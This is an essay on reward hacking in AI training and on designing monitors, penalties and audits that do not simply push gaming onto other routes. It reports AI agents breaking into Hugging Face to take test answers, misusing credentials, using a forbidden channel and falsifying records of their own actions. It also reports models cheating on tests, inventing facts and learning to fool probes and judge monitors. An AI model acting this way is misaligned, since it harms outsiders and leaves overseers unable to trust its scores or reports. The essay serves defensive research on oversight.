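Multiplying the penalties in the score by up to 20 delayed the first successful loophole, but the model still found most of the loopholes. When asked to review its own plans, it caught only 37% of the loopholes. The plans were only text, and an AI system judged their consequences, so these figures don't measure how much damage a deployed system would do.

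A business simulation could test displacement more directly. An agent would run a shop and earn reward for the balance in its bank account. The agent could edit the record of that balance in one version, while a separate program would keep the record in the other and prevent the agent from changing it. The researchers would count unpaid suppliers and customers still owed refunds, but neither count would affect the reward. If the agent mistreated more people when it couldn't edit the record, securing the record would have caused the shift.

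### Breaking in for the answers

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, 2026) summarizes the accounts given by the two companies and an independent investigation. According to OpenAI, the agents searched for solutions to the test's challenges, found exposed credentials and used information from outside the test to improve their performance.

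About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a channel they were not supposed to use, and roughly 700 took part in the intrusion. Some also tried to falsify records of their own actions, and about 7% of those attempts succeeded. Hugging Face disabled an affected service and removed the agents' access.

The agents harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test, but their hack was still mainly tampering, because a high score doesn't show that an agent can solve the challenges if it has taken the answers. The agents had to take harmful actions in the world to corrupt the measurement, like the systems in Christiano's story that used force to protect a false record. Tampering is therefore not always less harmful than distorting the world. In this case, better protection for the answers and credentials might have prevented both the real harm and the false scores.

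The incident also doesn't show that monitoring pushed the agents into the break-in, because no comparable group took the test under looser monitoring. The agents had faced difficult or impossible challenges and looked for other ways to complete them, so the lack of an honest way to complete them is at least as plausible a cause.

Ozer and colleagues simulated such incidents, in which an agent has to get through five stages before it harms an outsider. Incidents occurred in 2.5% of runs with weak controls, 1.1% with stronger monitoring alone and 0.3% with several strong controls together. But the researchers chose the inputs themselves. And because better monitoring could only lower the risk in their model, the simulation couldn't show displacement even if monitoring causes it in practice.

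### How AI agents differ from managers

Managers have few chances to experiment. A finance chief might report earnings four times a year, while the model that Lyu and colleagues trained produced 76,800 responses in a single run. Even in a run that large, a hack that appeared once in 10,000 responses would turn up only about eight times, and each pattern that took over had earned reward at least 234 times before it did. A long and harmful plan is much less likely to appear by chance than a stray bracket, so this kind of training will tend to find simple ways to fool the judge.

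Agents that can plan depend less on luck to find exploits. In Thaman's benchmark, models that showed their reasoning gave a written rationale for 72% of their exploits, often treating the exploit as an efficient way to do the task. Opus 5 found exploits far more easily when it could read the grader's code. As agents get better at working out how a score is calculated, they should need fewer attempts to find another way to raise it, including ways that involve real actions.

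Penalties also affect managers and AI systems differently. Seeing someone else punished can deter a manager, but a penalty in training changes an AI system only when the monitor catches a violation during that training. In the simulated society, the model learned to write plans that complied with the rules, so even a penalty 20 times as large did not prevent them.

On the other hand, some AI agents respond strongly to instructions that might have little effect on a manager with a bonus at stake. On one set of impossible coding tasks, GPT-5's cheating fell from 92% to 1% when a stricter prompt told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. On a harder set, Zhong and colleagues let agents hand a flawed task to a human, which reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The tested models had finished training, so they lost no reward by stopping. If stopping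 earned nothing during training, a model might learn to ignore that option.

Most of the AI agents in these experiments could affect much less than a manager, who can cancel a research project or order a factory to overproduce. A test agent may be able to change only a few files. The two-route model represents this limit as a high value of c, the number that sets how quickly distortion becomes harder. Suppose each agent has to close a gap of 10 points, and stricter monitoring raises a from 1 to 4.

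| Agent's access to the world | Distortion before | Distortion after |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow (c = 100) | 0.1 points | 0.4 points |
| Wide (c = 4) | 2 points | 5 points |

The same change in monitoring displaces about 10 times more gaming into the world when the agent has wide access than when its access is narrow. Experiments in closed test environments could therefore show almost no harmful displacement even if it would be common among agents that spend money, send messages or manage staff.

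The ability to do the honest work matters for AI agents as well as managers. Thaman made the tasks harder without adding new exploits, raising the typical number of steps in an honest solution from 12 to 23. The exploit rate rose in all 13 models, including from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For models that started near zero, the individual increases were too small to be reliable, but the pattern across all 13 is clear.

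Lyu and colleagues found exploitation only on hard problems, and their training method suggests why. It compares eight answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the judge accepts a share q of the answers, each accepted answer counts for

*√(7(1 − q) / 8q)*

which is about 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% and 0.7 when it accepts 64%. A fake answer that passes on a hard problem may be the only one of the eight to earn reward, so the model learns a lot from it. On an easy problem, it competes with several correct answers.

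Zhong and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with more cheating on tasks whose original versions had been easier. But no task in their experiment had an honest solution, so an easier task did not make honesty more attractive. It may only have made the code easier to understand and the cheating easier to carry out. Cheating seems to depend on how hard the honest solution is compared with the alternatives.

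This is difficult to avoid in training. If the judge accepts all eight answers, none scores higher than the others and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore have a reason to use problems that the model often fails, which are also where a hack gets the most reward.

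## How to design monitors that do not merely move the problem

Developers can't simply avoid the hard problems where hacking is rewarded most, but they can choose which routes to a high score to check and how heavily to penalize a hack. They can also test afterwards whether the hacking stopped or only shifted to another route.

### List the routes before closing one

A hypothetical company uses an AI agent to handle refund requests and gives it 10 points for each case it closes within a day. If a check catches the agent cheating on a case, the agent keeps the 10 points but receives a 30-point penalty.

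| Way to close a case without resolving it | Type of gaming | Chance of detection | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the case log | Tampering | 90% | −17 |
| Mark an open case as closed | Tampering | 60% | −8 |
| Refund every claim without checking it | World distortion | 10% | +7 |
| Talk customers out of valid claims | World distortion | 5% | +8.5 |

Raising detection of log edits from 90% to 99% would gain the company little, even though it already knows how to check the log, because the agent already loses by editing it. The agent gains from the last two routes until the chance of detection passes one in three, and the company can't see this until it has listed them.

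Making the list takes work, but these methods can help. Everitt and colleagues' causal diagrams can show which sensors an agent would benefit from controlling. Zeng and colleagues showed that agents told to cheat can find flaws in a grader. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) adds a check that developers can run before training. They give the grader constructed answers whose correct grades they know, then measure how far its grades are from the correct ones.

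These methods mostly find ways to tamper. A grader that accurately records closed cases would pass such a check even if the agent had talked customers out of valid claims. Someone who knows the business has to look for other ways to get the same number.

Designers also have to decide which routes count as gaming. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained a model on arithmetic puzzles in which it had to reach a target number but knew only a range containing it. A file held the exact number, but the model was instructed not to open it. The target was always the lowest number in the range, so the model could score just as well by learning that pattern. Fel and colleagues count any solution as honest if the model didn't open the file. A designer who wanted the model to search for an unknown number would have to count using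 the pattern as gaming too.

### Keep coverage comparable across routes

In the two-route model, if only the checks on reports become stricter, an agent with a fixed target shifts towards distortion. The next table keeps the earlier 10-point gap and adds the case where distortion also becomes harder.

| Change | Tampering | Distortion | Cost to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 40 |
| Tampering four times as hard | 5 | 5 | 100 |
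| Both routes four times as hard | 8 | 2 | 160 |

An agent with 120 at stake keeps gaming under the first change, with more distortion than before, but stops gaming under the second. Liu and Xia's experiment is consistent with this, since most of the shift between routes disappeared when the monitor covered them equally.

Coverage is comparable when no route offers a much higher expected reward than the others, after allowing for the chance of detection and the size of the penalty. This doesn't require inspecting every route equally often, and routes that do more damage deserve stricter checks.

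The main drawback is false accusations. A check on whether a sale took place will rarely flag an honest manager, but in the earlier example an auditor who objected to every research cut was wrong three times out of four. Designers can send suspicious actions to a human reviewer instead of penalizing them automatically, although reviewers are expensive. They can also reward plans before anyone sees their results, as in MONA.

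### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty works if it makes hacking earn less reward than an honest attempt. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, by Wong, Engels and Nanda, tests this on three tasks. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, ten times under each condition, with the training data in a different order each time.

| Task | What earned reward | How the model hacked |
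|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3 points for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiled | Replaced the tests with its own |
| Medical advice | 1 point for agreeing with a physician, 0.5 for a wrong answer that agreed with the patient | Agreed with the patient's mistaken guess |
| Short biographies | Accuracy, quality and detail, with detail counting double | Invented facts |

The first method tried in the coding task was a simple penalty for any answer that a monitor flagged. One monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The other was a judge, a larger language model that reads the answer. With either monitor, most runs still ended in hacking.

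They then simulated monitors by taking the correct verdicts and flipping some at random. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat real ones of similar or higher accuracy, both at suppressing hacking and at preserving the model's ability to solve problems.

Wong and colleagues explain the success of the 90% monitor by comparing average rewards. A hack earns 3.5 points and, with a penalty of 3 points, loses 2.7 on average, which leaves 0.8. An honest attempt earns 0.5 for code that compiles, plus 3 points about 35% of the time, for an average of 1.55. If the monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, this falls to about 1.25, so honesty still pays better. (They describe the false alarms as affecting only correct attempts, but that would give about 1.45.)

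The same arithmetic gives the accuracy that a monitor with random errors needs before honest attempts pay as well as hacking.

| Penalty | Model solves 20% | Model solves 35% | Model solves 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | Impossible | Impossible | 100% |
| 3 points | 90% | 83% | 75% |
| 6 points | 70% | 66% | 63% |

With a penalty of 1.5 points, a model that solves 35% of problems does better by hacking even if the monitor catches every hack. This fits the experiments, in which light or infrequent penalties did not reduce hacking.

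The table also suggests why easier problems help. Without a monitor, every run ended in hacking when the model could initially solve 20% of the problems, but only 60% of runs did when it could solve 49%. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easier set. Doubling the length of the easy runs made little difference, so the easier problems did not just delay the hacking.

The calculation supports a large penalty only if the monitor's errors stay random. In one version of the experiment, the penalty grew with the monitor's suspicion score and could reach twice the reward for a correct answer. In 40% of those runs, the model stopped solving problems and learned to lower the score instead. The penalty was so large that lowering the score affected the total reward more than solving the problems did.

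### Errors that a model can learn

A real monitor makes systematic mistakes, and a model can learn to exploit them during training. With the probe, the model first produced more of the hacks that the probe already missed, and later its internal activity changed in ways that lowered the probe's score. With the judge, the model learned to make its hacks look more innocent.

The probe's initial accuracy doesn't explain why it did worse than the simulated 70% monitor. On test data, the probe caught 51% of hacks and wrongly flagged about 10% of other answers. By the arithmetic above, hacking initially earned about 0.7 points more than an honest attempt, almost the same as with the simulated monitor. This supports Wong and colleagues' view that patterns in the errors matter more than accuracy before training.

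Adding a second judge may not help much. After the model had trained against one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%, because all four shared a weakness.

The researchers also could not tell from a test before training which judge would work best. Four judges did about equally well on the test, but the model solved 19.4% of problems after training with one of them and 12.7% after training with another. Developers therefore need to try a monitor in a training run before they rely on it.

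Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to the other two tasks. They lowered the threshold for flagging an answer, used easier problems and chose a stronger judge. With the probe, they dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them. In the medical task, hacking fell by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography task, the improved judge reduced hacking by 86 points, but the probe by only 9.

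These results come from one small model and tasks whose loopholes the researchers already knew. The model had no way to take a harmful action outside the conversation in any of the tasks, so the study can't show whether the monitors pushed it to distort the world instead. Wong and colleagues also warn that monitoring is no substitute for designing the training task carefully.

### Change the reward without training on the monitor's score

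When a monitor reads a model's internal activity, using the monitor's score to change the reward is safer than training the model directly to lower that score.

In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, by Ustaomeroglu and Qu, the problems with direct penalties appeared late in training. The best of them kept hacking low for about the first 300 of 720 training steps, but by the end three of the four direct methods had failed in all three runs. A developer who stopped at step 300 could easily have chosen the wrong method.

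Fel and colleagues found a similar risk, that training can make the monitor itself less accurate. With ordinary training, the model opened the forbidden file in about 15% of attempts at first and in all of them within ten updates. Using the monitor in training, either directly or indirectly, stopped this, and the model learned to solve 96% to 98% of the puzzles without opening the file. But direct training reduced the original monitor's accuracy from 98% to 57%, where guessing would give 50%. With the indirect methods, its accuracy stayed between 87% and 90%.

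A new monitor fitted after training recovered 97% to 98% accuracy in every case. The information was still there, but the old monitor no longer read it correctly, so developers should refit monitors during long runs. This requires a supply of correctly labeled hacks.

Changing only the reward isn't always safe, since Wong and colleagues found that it could also teach a model to evade a probe. Their result may differ from those of the other two studies because their standard probe learned from general examples of deception, while the other two used examples of coding hacks or of the forbidden action itself. A probe built for a known hack may be harder to evade, but it detects fewer kinds of misbehavior.

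A separate experiment by Ustaomeroglu and Qu shows the danger of monitoring for too few kinds of hack. They used their monitor to steer a trained model away from hacking as it wrote. Attacks on the grading program fell from 24 of 64 answers to none, but some answers still returned the expected results without computing them. The monitor had learned to recognize attacks on the grader, so the lack of a warning was little evidence that an answer was free of this other kind of hack.

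Dropping flagged answers from training is a gentler option. The model earns no reward for those answers, but it also doesn't learn from them what to avoid. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, dropping them stopped the model from learning to shift its internal activity, though it still found hacks that the probe missed. In Fel and colleagues' experiment, dropping the answers that opened the file prevented hacking in only one of three runs.

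### Random checks

Developers often can't check everything, so they might use surprise checks to discourage gaming everywhere at once. Whether this works depends on how many checks they run.

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares school tests to speed traps. Suppose there are 10 roads, the fine for speeding is $100 and speeding is worth $30 to a driver. If the police hide two patrols at random, speeders pay an average of $20, counting those who aren't caught, so everyone speeds. If the police announce where the two patrols are, drivers slow down on those roads. With four hidden patrols, the average rises to $40 and drivers slow down everywhere. Secrecy therefore helps only if there are enough patrols. Lazear similarly recommends telling students who find learning difficult exactly what a test requires.

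Police can also concentrate their checks in certain periods. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows that occasional periods of heavy enforcement can be the best policy, and finds support for this in Belgian traffic data. In the example, two patrols every day deter nobody, but four patrols on half the days would deter speeding on those days if drivers knew that a crackdown was under way.

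A designer can also keep the scoring rule uncertain. Suppose an employer will toss a coin after the work is done. If it lands heads, the employer pays $8 per point for the first task and $2 per point for the second. If it lands tails, the rates are reversed. A worker who earns 10 points on one task gets either $80 or $20, while a worker who earns 5 points on each gets $50 for certain. The average is $50 either way, so the uncertainty encourages only workers who dislike risk to balance the two tasks.

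*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models this trade-off with an employer who needs two tasks done and a worker who alone knows which is easier. With a simple published pay rule, the employer can't get both types of worker to put effort into both tasks, even by offering a choice of contracts. Keeping the worker uncertain about the pay rates can solve this, but the employer has to pay more to make up for the risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that a published rule is better if the worker has no private information, the worker hardly minds risk, or the employer has little need for balance between the tasks. Uncertain rates can be better if, for example, the worker finds one task only slightly easier.

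Standard reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, so an AI system has no similar dislike of risk. It treats the coin toss the same as a published rate of $5 per task. Random checks can still deter hacking, but only by lowering its average reward.

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a coding task much like that of Wong and colleagues. A basic test checked every answer, and a better test that needed more resources checked about a third of those that passed. A hack scored 3.5 points if the better test didn't check it and −2.5 if it did. With random checks, a hack averaged about 1.5 points, compared with 0.5 for an honest failure. A model that could solve fewer than about a third of the problems would score higher by hacking.

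With the random checks, 46% to 56% of answers were hacks by the end of training. When the researchers instead chose which answers to check, they used about half as many checks, and hacking fell almost to zero within about ten steps.

They started with the problems on which the fewest answers passed, because a hack influences training most there. By their formula, a hack that is the only one of 16 answers to pass counts nearly seven times as much as one that passes along with 11 others.

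The penalty mattered as much as the choice of checks. When the researchers gave a hack the same 0.5 points as an honest failure, targeted checks worked no better than random ones. If every passing answer to a problem is a hack, that correction makes all the rewards equal, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A reward of −2.5 puts the hack as far below an honest failure as it had been above it, so the model learns to avoid the hack instead of repeating it. With the weaker correction, hacking also spread to problems that the targeted checks did not cover first, a displacement caused by uneven coverage.

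Random checks can also work if each one carries a larger correction to make up for unchecked answers. In a second task, two methods of this kind suppressed hacking, but their results were noisier, and the models scored 6 to 12 percentage points lower on held-out problems than with targeted checks. Random sampling is more useful for estimating how often a model hacks, because a sample of suspicious answers would exaggerate the rate.

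### Measure something that earns no reward

A rising reward can hide a falling success rate. Suppose a grader accepts 60% of answers at first, and 10% of those are hacks. Later it accepts 80%, and 40% of those are hacks. The reward has risen, but correct answers have fallen from 54% to 48% of the total.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that a monitor that uses only the training record cannot tell which accepted answers are correct. The proof assumes a fixed grader that accepts every correct answer and possibly some wrong ones. Because the grader rewards all accepted answers equally, training proceeds the same way whichever of them are correct. No correction based only on the record can therefore guarantee fewer hacks without risking fewer correct answers.

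Someone therefore has to supply outside information about correctness. Moya and colleagues audited some accepted answers and used the results to correct training, which reduced hacks and raised correctness in their experiments. But once an audit changes the reward, the agent can learn to satisfy the audit. Developers also need to audit a separate sample whose results never enter the reward, just as the satellite data never entered Chinese officials' pollution scores.

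A held-out measure can mislead if it combines several qualities into one number. In Wong and colleagues' biography task, the unmonitored model scored 1.46 on the overall measure and the model with the best judge scored 1.25. But only 11% of the first model's factual claims were found to be correct, compared with 32% of the second's. The first model's extra detail raised its overall score by more than its made-up claims lowered it, so a developer who looked only at that score would have chosen the wrong model.

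*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in coding, found that a hack can occasionally pass even the held-out tests, so researchers who want to find every hack also need to check the answers that pass. A held-out measure also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the best held-out score, the measure has become a weak reward.

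### A test for displacement

To test for displacement, a developer could train the same agent under loose checks on tampering and under strict ones, then count how often it tampers and how often it distorts the world in each case. The agent must have some way to distort the world, as in the simulated shop described earlier. In the following example, the numbers are invented and no run contains both kinds of gaming.

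| Outcome | Loose checks, 1,000 runs | Strict checks, 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 120 | 20 |
| World distortion | 15 | 55 |
| Neither | 865 | 925 |

Strict checks prevent 100 cases of tampering and add 40 of distortion, so 40% of the prevented tampering is displaced. Total gaming falls from 135 cases to 75. But if a distortion does more than 2.5 times as much harm as an act of tampering, strict checks do more harm than good.

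These counts are imprecise. Sampling error alone gives a 95% range of roughly 24 to 56 for the extra distortions. The displaced share could be from about 23% to 60%, and the break-even harm ratio from about 1.7 to 4.3. If the developer had seen the same rates in only 100 runs under each condition, it couldn't be confident that distortion had risen at all.

Repeating the test on one trained model doesn't remove all the uncertainty, because the same method can succeed in one training run and fail in another. Testing ten models 100 times each would be better than testing one model 1,000 times, although training ten models costs more. The developer also needs to train the agent under the strict checks for long enough that it could find other routes.

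Distortions that nobody thought to count are a harder problem. If the inspectors recognize only half of the distortions under both conditions, the true numbers are 30 and 110. In that case 80% of the tampering is displaced, and the stricter checks do net harm if a distortion is more than 1.25 times as bad as an act of tampering.

A held-out measure of total harm can reveal the gap. If an act of tampering costs customers $100 and a distortion costs them $200, then by the original counts, strict checks should save customers $2,000 per 1,000 runs. If customers' losses instead rise by $3,000, they are $5,000 higher than predicted. The difference could be due to chance or a wrong estimate of the costs, but it gives the developer reason to look for a route missing from the list.

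### When to leave a loophole open

Closing a loophole can remove the easiest way to see that an agent is willing to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) builds loopholes into command-line tasks so that software can reliably flag any agent that uses them, without anyone having to judge the transcript.

The same idea could apply outside a benchmark. Suppose 100 runs use a known hack that does one unit of harm each, and software catches 95 of them before anyone uses the results, so the total harm is 5. If the developer closes the loophole, 90 of those runs may become honest while the other 10 switch to an undetectable hack that does 10 units of harm each, raising the total to 100. Even if only one run switched, the total would be 10, so closing the loophole would still be a mistake.

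The case for leaving a loophole open depends on catching the hack before it does damage and on not rewarding it. If developers let training reward a hack in one task, the hack can spread to others. In Fel and colleagues' experiment, the original model opened a forbidden solution file in 30% of chess puzzles. After ordinary training on arithmetic puzzles rewarded the model for opening the file in that task, it opened the chess file in 99% of chess puzzles, although it had never trained on chess.

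Penalizing the hack avoids this but brings back the risk of evasion. *hacktrace* (2026) points out that using a monitor as a training signal changes the behavior the monitor has to detect. Leaving loopholes open is therefore safer in evaluations whose results don't feed back into training. Even there, a capable agent might recognize the bait and cheat elsewhere instead.

Leaving loopholes open is harder to justify when doing so harms other people. Investors may lose money on accounts that a regulator knows are biased, and other firms may conclude that they can bias theirs too. Terry and colleagues' model gives a reason not to eliminate false reporting completely, but it doesn't justify making penalties weaker than they are today.
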